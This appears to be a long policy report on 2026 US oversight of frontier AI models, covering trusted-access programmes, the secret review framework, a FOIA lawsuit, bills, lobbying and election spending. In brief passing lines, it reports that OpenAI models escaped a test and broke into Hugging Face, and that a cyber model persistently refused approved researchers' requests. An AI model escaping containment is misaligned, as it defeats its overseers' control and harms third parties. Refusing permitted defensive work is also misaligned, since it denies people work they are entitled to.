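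Cost can also limit who gets access. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and community banks. It is starting in the United States and says partner countries will follow. The subsidy could give access to many organisations that Glasswing would not have chosen, but a utility with no security staff will also need someone to act on what the model finds.

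### Published criteria and appeals

Under Executive Order 14409, the government and developers together choose trusted partners, who get covered frontier models before others. The order sets no criteria for choosing them. FAS warns that the government could pick commercial winners, perhaps from firms it already knows, and compares the arrangement with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. CISA set up that group in 2021 to bring companies and agencies together on cyber defence, but never published clear conditions for joining. Its first members were largely big cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join.

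Five of the nine early members that FAS names were also launch partners in Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. This may be appropriate, since these companies run or protect much of the world's software. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether they got in on merit or through their connections.

FAS wants NIST to publish criteria after a public comment period, at a cost of about $2.5 million. A trusted partner might have to:

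- have a record of protecting critical infrastructure and a specific use for the model
- be able to keep its access secure
- offer a public benefit that matches the commercial advantage it gains
- log its use and accept responsibility for it

A partner could be a customer of the developer, but that could not be the reason for choosing it. The government would re-evaluate partners periodically.

These criteria would let an organisation judge its chances of getting access and work on what it lacks. The security requirement is a problem for a small water utility, which may need help precisely because its security is poor. The utility could use the model through a better-protected partner, or get only the results of a scan. The commercial test is hard to apply because nobody has a good way to weigh a security company's profits against attacks that didn't happen.

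The people who lost access in August needed a reason for the decision and a person with the power to change it, which criteria alone would not have given them. Criminals could use detailed reasons to learn how to pass the checks, but a developer can say that an identity document failed without explaining how it spotted the problem. A deadline for answering also matters, because a defender who loses a tool during an attack can't wait a month.

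### Signs that a scheme is failing

- Outsiders get in. AI Law Wiki mentions a report that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions.
- Approved members still can't do the work they joined to do. Researchers complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of OpenAI's advanced requests.
- Members report many more flaws, but repairs don't keep up.
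- Attackers can download a model that does the restricted task, and the restriction stays in place.
- Most members are large companies or the developer's existing customers, and small applicants wait much longer.
- The developer doesn't publish how many applicants it rejects, how many members it removes, or how often members misuse the model.
- People who lose access by mistake get help only after complaining in public.
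- The date for wider access keeps moving, with no new evidence of danger.

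## How the federal government sets its review rules

The US government reviews new AI models under Executive Order 14409, a public document that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The reviews also follow a seven-page framework that officials wrote to carry out the order but have not published. The Commerce Department's export powers are separate from both, and officials can use them whether or not a developer has cooperated.

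### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) contains the main provisions. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model.

The NSA director decides which models are over the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. NIST, which runs CAISI, helps design the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about a particular model. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon would not be covered.

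The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners who get early access.

In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as coming before its public release. If the partners then get the model a month before the public does, the government could have it two months before the public.

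The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming in those 30 days. It gives them no power to fail a model or to extend the review.

Section 3(c) bars officials from reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports, so the June directive to Anthropic did not break the order. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. A developer whose review took 60 days could not sue the government for breaking the 30-day limit.

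The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate efforts to find and repair software flaws. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. It could help with the backlog of unrepaired flaws, but it may be short of money. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in 2027.

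### Is the review voluntary?

Review is legally voluntary, and the order imposes no penalty on a developer that declines. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published an argument that the administration could not lawfully have made review mandatory without a new law or an existing statutory power, and the order cites no such power. Courts would quickly stop an attempt to require review without that authority. The Congressional Research Service also treats refusal as a real possibility and warns that the system will have gaps if major developers stay out.

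In practice, a developer may not feel free to refuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June export controls implicitly threatened every other company. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. OpenAI released the model widely only after the administration had reportedly approved it.

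Some conservatives agree with the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that once the White House decides a model is a national security risk, its developer cannot realistically refuse (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

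The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence of how the administration behaves, but not of what the framework requires, because it happened before the framework was finished. Using export controls again would also create political problems for the government, which faced protests from security experts and questions from Congress in June.

Even so, a company preparing to sell shares to the public would probably rather wait 30 days than risk having to shut down its best product within 90 minutes. So although review is legally voluntary, calling it "voluntary" is misleading about the choice developers face. If a developer declined review, released a very capable model and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence that review is voluntary in practice. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened, because the list of participants is secret.

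### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished by its August 1 deadline. The official would not describe it, and said of unclassified documents "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The administration's stated reason was, in effect, that it did not have to publish the framework. Many people had expected to read it because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* pointed out that nothing in the order requires its release.

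Officials went through the framework with companies at the White House on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended. Gao counts more than ten companies in all, while a source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room. Everyone else has had to rely on leaks, which agree on several points:

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework reportedly doesn't define the last two clearly.
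- Developers should submit a version close to the one they will launch.
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with a log of who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

Testing a nearly finished version makes sense because an earlier checkpoint can perform quite differently, but it leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem. Limiting employees' use of the model could also be useful, since an unreleased model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. But developers use their best models for their own research, and losing access to one for a month gives them a reason to decline.

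The framework exempts open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The exemption is easier to defend on practical grounds, because many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

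Smaller American developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. Some expect that fewer obstacles will let them catch up faster. Others told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Publishing the framework would at least clear that up.

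In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right sent a letter asking the White House to release its AI review framework, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for federal AI rules, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the effort. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. A company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a smaller rival has to guess what they require.

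In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. AISI was still publishing tests of OpenAI's models with safeguards off in December, so any such ban is probably incomplete.

### Protect Democracy's request

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. It asked the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the programme. It sued on September 1, having received no records.

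Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) explains the hurry. New models were going through the review every few weeks, and California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, lists California state senator Josh Becker among those who gave statements in support.

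Two weeks later the science office released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was blacked out. The pages did show that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On October 30 the government answered it by withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Its index describes them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

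| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

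The national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified. In August a White House official talked about the framework as if it were unclassified, and Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) relied on that remark. By October the government was warning that releasing the records could do "grave damage to national security". The framework may contain some classified details, or officials may have classified it later. Either way, they would normally have to release any parts they could safely separate from the rest, but they say there are none.

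The index also covers trusted partners, whose names the government says it drew from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. The FAS proposal, by contrast, would not allow a partner to be chosen for being a developer's customer. The first of the messages dates from June 25, more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were approving partners before they had settled the rules for doing so.

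The government cited the draft order from May as the programme's legal authority. That draft predates both the final order and the June export controls, so it can't show how officials justified later decisions.

Protect Democracy can still reasonably argue that the "internal advice" exemption doesn't apply, since it mainly protects discussion before a decision. Courts have often refused to let agencies use it to hide the policy they actually apply. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely. But that directive was unclassified, and the argument won't matter if the judge in Protect Democracy's case accepts that the framework is properly classified.

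Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November, and the framework is still unpublished as of early December. Even this delay is short by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, during which several new models could come out.

### What there is a case for keeping secret

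The case for secrecy is clearest for the test questions, because a developer could train a model on them or train it to fail them. Details of unfixed flaws and unreleased models should also stay secret. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. Developers need some idea of it to plan releases, but if they knew it exactly, they could aim just below it. The government could publish a rough description, such as "able to take over a defended company network without help", and keep the exact score secret.

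There is also some case for hiding the names of trusted partners, since a spy seeking an unreleased model could use them to choose targets. But officials could still publish the number of partners and the kinds of organisation they belong to. They could also publish the names once the model is on general sale, when the list is less useful to a spy.

The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker. Knowing who decides, how long they have, what makes an organisation eligible and how to appeal would not help anyone attack a network. An enemy might learn roughly when the government holds a new model, but the order already reveals that. If the procedure is secret, Congress can't check whether officials follow it, and an excluded company can't learn why it was left out. The order provides no appeal, and none of the leaks mention one.

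NIST has handled this division well in the past. In 1997 it invited the world's cryptographers to propose a new standard cipher (a method for scrambling data) and published the criteria for choosing one. It accepted 15 candidates and let anyone try to break them. Cryptographers found a weakness in one, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and published a long report explaining why. The NSA advised NIST during the competition and later approved the cipher for top-secret information.

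A good cipher stays safe even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key. An AI review could follow the same principle by publishing its method and hiding only the questions, which testers can replace if they leak. The comparison is imperfect, because the competition took more than three years, by which time any AI model under review would be obsolete. A leaked key also exposes only the data it protected, whereas a leaked set of hard cyber tasks may take months to replace.

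In a different standard from the same period, the government did not explain how it chose the "seed" numbers used to generate cryptographic curves, though doing so would have taken almost no effort. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many internet connections, needs everyone to agree on a curve, and whoever picks it might choose one with a weakness that only they know. The NSA supplied the curves for a NIST standard adopted in 2000. It had generated each by putting a seed through a one-way function, so that nobody could choose a curve directly.

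But nobody explained where the seeds came from. If one curve in a million had a secret weakness, somebody could have tried about a million seeds to find a weak curve. Suspicion grew after documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had weakened another NIST standard, a random number generator that NIST later withdrew. Partly for this reason, many developers moved to a curve designed outside government.

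People who searched for the answer relied on an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a different origin in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. One of its Claude models had traced the seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it that month in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. This origin makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible, and the NSA could probably have explained it in a sentence or two when it supplied the curves.

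There may be nothing improper about the AI framework either, but people who distrust the administration, or who compete with the companies that have read it, have no way to check.

### Three ways to restrict a model

The government can restrict an AI model through an export directive to its developer, a public rule, or a new law written for the purpose.

| Route | Notice | Reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
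| Export directive to one company | None required | May stay secret | Very limited |
| Public rule-making | Usually a month or two for comments | Published, with answers to the main objections | Courts can strike down a poorly reasoned rule |
| New statute | Public bill and votes | Congress can require officials to give them | Whatever the statute provides, plus constitutional claims |

**Export directives.** The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) compares the June action to the "is informed" letters that the Bureau of Industry and Security sends to tell a single exporter that it needs a licence for a certain product. Nvidia received one about sales to China. The letters are fast, which helps in an emergency, and they don't alert an adversary in advance.

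Export control rules offer little protection to the company. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public comment and allow ordinary court review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority for the June directive plausible, though the facts were unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his larger complaint is that no coherent legal standard governs when officials should use this power.

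Export law is also poorly suited to online models. Tech Policy Press notes that export rules deal with the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, while people all over the world use an online model continuously. This mismatch is much of the reason an order about foreigners also shut out Americans.

Courts can check some actions against a single company. On August 28 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The designation rested on different powers from the export controls, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the June directive was lawful. The ruling came about six months after the dispute began. If a court had taken that long over the June directive, it would have ruled months after the government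 lifted it.

**Public rule-making.** An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects public comments, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. An agency needs authority from Congress to issue a rule, and no existing law clearly provides it for reviewing AI models in general. The agency can skip the comments if the rule involves a "military or foreign affairs function", which covers most export rules.

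The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments anyway in May 2015, when it proposed controls on "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. The United States had agreed to these controls with about 40 other countries, mainly to keep surveillance tools away from repressive governments. The bureau received more than 260 comments. Security companies and researchers explained that defenders use the same tools and knowledge, and that someone might need a licence just to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw.

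The bureau dropped the proposal, and American officials went back to renegotiate with outside experts, including Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon report in 2026. In 2017 the countries agreed to exempt reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in 2022, with a broad exception for legitimate security work.

Commenters caught the mistake of restricting defenders along with attackers, which the June directive later repeated. But the process took nearly seven years, during which the United States lacked a control that many of its partners already had. An agency that needs to move faster can often put an interim rule into effect immediately and take comments afterwards.

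Congress could pass a statute that lets officials act quickly under set conditions. A proposal published by War on the Rocks would put the burden of proof on the government. A restriction could continue only with a written decision based on an independently validated finding, and it would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. Courts could review the result. The article also argues that a statute may be the only durable option, because under the "major questions doctrine" courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance.

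Under such a law, Commerce could still have restricted Fable 5 on June 12, but it would then have had to get someone to repeat Amazon's finding and put the result in writing, or let the model return. The Center for American Progress similarly wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. It accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and objects mainly to the lack of any check on it.

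A statute wouldn't end secrecy, because Congress can let officials classify their evidence, and a judge may then read it in private without the developer seeing it. Requiring a public, unclassified summary would help, as would letting developers' lawyers with security clearances read the rest.

### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law on how the government should review frontier models. Several bills would cover parts of the problem.

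The House Science Committee approved a measure in June that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI exists at the administration's discretion, so the measure would make it harder for a future administration to close the center.

The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23 with bipartisan support. Its sponsors took it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require developers to publish model cards, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat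 and co-sponsor, told Nolan's newsletter that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

These are mostly duties for developers, while the disputes of 2026 were largely about what officials may do. A developer that published everything the bill requires could probably still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received. The Center for American Progress also mentions an AI Kill Switch Act, and calls both bills early attempts to address the problem.

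The sponsors want national standards to replace varying state ones. The earlier draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California and New York have passed laws that impose some of the same duties, so the public would gain from a national version only if it required more disclosure or covered more developers than those laws do.

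Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor. One would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, which matches the FRONTIER Act. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to start again in the next one.

Congress could also use the renewal of a 2015 law to get answers. GOLD EAGLE depends on this law, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. An official has said that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress has been renewing the law for only months at a time, and in August the Senate voted to extend it to December 11. Legislators could make a longer renewal conditional on seeing the clearinghouse's terms, and ask for the framework at the same time.

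## How companies and coalitions reach federal decisions

Officials wrote the June order and the review framework without asking the public for comments, but they heard from some of the companies whose models they would review. Companies also try to influence federal decisions through phone calls, open letters, trade associations, lobbyists and election spending. Public filings cover much of the spending but few of the conversations, though the conversations probably had more effect on the decisions of 2026.

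### Private talks on drafts

President Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have given the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before trusted partners got it. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on June 2 sets the period at 30 days, according to a summary by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

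The final number is about four-fifths of the way from the draft's 90 to the industry's 14. This doesn't prove that the companies won the argument, since they may have asked for 14 expecting to settle for more, and officials may have proposed 90 expecting to settle for less. The records the government withheld in October include another draft, dated May 24, three days after the rejection. It might show whether officials had already shortened the period by then.

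Thirty days is enough for many automated cyber tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's hardest network, for example, took about 15 hours each. An investigation like METR's at Anthropic, which took eleven weeks, would need longer. A shorter review lets the developer start selling earlier and gives rivals less time to catch up.

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought the companies had lost on most of their other complaints. The government still sets the standard for covered models and has a say in which partners get them early, and companies still fear that a voluntary system will become mandatory. As a lobbying firm, BGR has some reason to tell clients that there is more to fight for. But the only other notable difference it found between the two texts was that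 NIST's advice now goes through the Secretary of Commerce.

In July, the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reportedly edited a draft of the framework. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell what they changed. The leaked terms limit the access a developer's own staff have to a model during its review, which suggests the companies didn't get everything they might have wanted.

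Officials had good reason to consult these three companies, which know how to store an unreleased model safely and how long tests take. But the companies also compete with developers who never saw the draft. By contrast, when the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed controls on intrusion software in 2015, anyone could read the comments and compare them with what the bureau did next.

### Calls from executives

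A large company can reach senior officials quickly. In June, Amazon's chief executive raised his researchers' finding with the White House by phone, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models the next day.

The timing of the calls suggests that they likely had some influence on the directive. They may not have been the main cause, because some officials reportedly wanted controls before Fable 5 came out. Notes of the calls or a draft of the directive from before June 11 would help settle this.

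The calls are also weak evidence of what the companies wanted. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, stood to lose money from a shutdown, which counts against the idea that it was trying to hurt a competitor. The other companies that called might have had more to gain, but nobody has named them.

Lobbying records are unlikely to fill the gap. Under federal law, an employee generally has to register as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time, so a chief executive who makes an occasional call usually doesn't have to. Companies' filings list topics and agencies, but not individual conversations. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department between April and June, and that export controls were among their main topics. This shows that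 Anthropic lobbied Commerce in the quarter when Commerce restricted its models, but not what the company said or whether the lobbying helped.

### The July and August letters

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", or control how fast the most advanced AI develops. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

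The letter came from individual employees, but some company leaders also supported it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories, and both companies endorsed the letter almost immediately. By one count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Very few xAI employees seem to have signed.

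The leading companies could gain from the government-run slowdown the signatories wanted. A company that slows down alone loses ground, but a slowdown run by governments would also hold back its rivals and might preserve the lead of whoever was ahead. Geoff Penington, a signatory at OpenAI, pointed out that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust issues, because competitors who agree to limit what they make may be breaking the law. Government involvement could solve that problem. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI labs were discussing antitrust in Washington that quarter.

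These employees may also have had motives other than self-interest. Many presumably own shares that would lose value if progress slowed. They also signed about a week after news that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, which gave them a new reason to worry about controlling AI.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter was too soft. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or human extinction. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks this was the right way to get so many people to sign. But an official who wanted to help would not know from the letter which danger to prepare for, or what measurement should trigger a slowdown.

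Congress has not passed a law on reviewing frontier models or pacing their development. So far, the letter's clearest effect is that OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that the world may need a way to slow down.

In August, OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a letter supported by more than 100 companies. The companies warned that AI-enabled attacks would become much more common within months, and asked every organisation to treat security as urgent. They asked governments for money for essential services, better sharing of threat information, and a faster expansion of trusted access programmes. They asked AI companies for access to models, "significant funding" and practical help.

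The letter's advice, if followed, would bring more customers to companies that sell AI models or security services. It recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. OpenAI had launched the current tiers of its trusted access programme the same month as the letter. The advice may still be right, since organisations are slow to install patches. OpenAI has also promised to pay for some of what it asked of AI companies.

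The August signatories asked for much less openness than the security experts who wrote to the government in June. The companies wanted more defenders to have access, but didn't ask officials to publish their tests, their criteria for trusted partners or the framework they had just finished. Some may not have cared, and others may not have wanted to criticise the officials who help decide who gets early access.

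Any federal action is hard to attribute to the August letter because some of the requested measures were already under way. According to BGR's summary of the June order, CISA had to extend AI-based security services to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. If these places now get more help, the reason could be the order or OpenAI's own plans.

### Trade associations and their opponents

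A trade association lets companies lobby together and share the cost. It can also argue for positions that no member wants to defend under its own name. OpenAI and Apple are among the partners of Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, told Bloomberg Government that if you have lobbied on technology policy, you have "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist".

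The Frontier Model Forum may matter more for risk assessment than the groups that lobby on bills. Its rating system for jailbreaks is only a proposal, but an agency that needed a scale quickly would find one already written by the developers.

Industries that feel threatened by AI have trade associations too. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Bloomberg Government also found that a songwriters' group, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic or Apple did. Both groups are concerned about copyright, so they counterbalance the AI companies in that dispute but have little reason to spend money lobbying on how the government tests models.

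That work falls mostly to civil-society groups with less access. The left-right coalition that asked for the review framework in September is hard to dismiss as partisan, but it has not received what it asked for. Three companies reportedly edited a draft of a document that these groups still cannot read.

### Lobbying money

Companies must report their federal lobbying spending to Congress every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million.

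Spending by those three companies is growing much faster than Meta's. Their combined total was 61% higher than a year earlier, while Meta's spending barely changed from the $5.8 million it spent in the third quarter of 2025. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) also reports that in that quarter Amazon spent $4.4 million, Google $3.6 million, Apple $2.5 million, Microsoft $2 million and Nvidia $1.9 million.

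Anthropic has been spending more on lobbying than OpenAI. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Both amounts were records, but their total was little more than half of what Meta spent the following quarter.

Those totals cover everything a company lobbies on. Meta's include privacy, online safety and taxes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much went to lobbying on AI testing. The same problem affects Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), which found that 11 companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million in the first quarter. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, also counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

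It is difficult to show what effect these efforts have had. POGO cites a count of at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress, about half aimed at reducing harms. None of the AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September had reached the House floor. This may suit companies that oppose regulation, but most bills fail anyway, and the national law that much of the industry wants hasn't passed either.

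### Election money

Most election spending by the AI industry goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Some donors also give to nonprofits that spend on politics without disclosing where the money came from. Critics call these nonprofits "dark money" groups.

Published totals differ widely because they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants stricter campaign finance rules, counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given by late September, a figure that includes dark money groups (*The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026). Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the difference was still in the bank, and the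 rest may have paid for staff, policy campaigns or other political work.

Some of the spending is also hard to trace. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog has alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

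AI companies and their staff have funded opposite sides:

| Network | Main funders | What the funders want |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit), Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers |
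| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI company employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making AI money a liability for candidates who take it |

The first two networks each have one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic allowed its contribution to be used only for policy education. This restriction probably matters less than it sounds, because a group that gets money for policy work can spend more of its other money on elections.

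Some of these divisions exist within OpenAI. Its president is one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future, while some of its staff have given to a group allied with Public First, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Hundreds of OpenAI employees also signed the July letter.

According to Gage, super PACs that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million on candidates, while those that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong, at least about elections, when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

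### The New York primary

The most expensive fight between the networks was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for the House seat and lost. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

Leading the Future had shown that a legislator who writes AI rules may face millions of dollars in attacks. That could discourage others from proposing such bills, though the effect is hard to measure. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network didn't get a friendlier candidate for its money. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, had Public First's support and won a House seat in November.

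### The November results

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race in the general election. Its super PACs backed the Republican, Darline Graham, with $4.8 million by Sataua's count, or about $4.1 million according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. The Republicans the network backed for competitive House seats in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

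In Florida's 25th District, the two networks backed opposing candidates. Leading the Future spent about $260,000 supporting the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First spent about $857,000 supporting the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won by five points. Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered, which is true only if this race doesn't count as competitive.

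A candidate's party predicted the results better than the source of the money did. Gage names 13 general-election candidates whom the two networks backed in these and other notable races. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom Public First had supported in his primary. Democrats took control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Most of these candidates might have done about as well without any AI money.

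The same caution applies to Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so the bad year doesn't explain his loss, but one race isn't much evidence.

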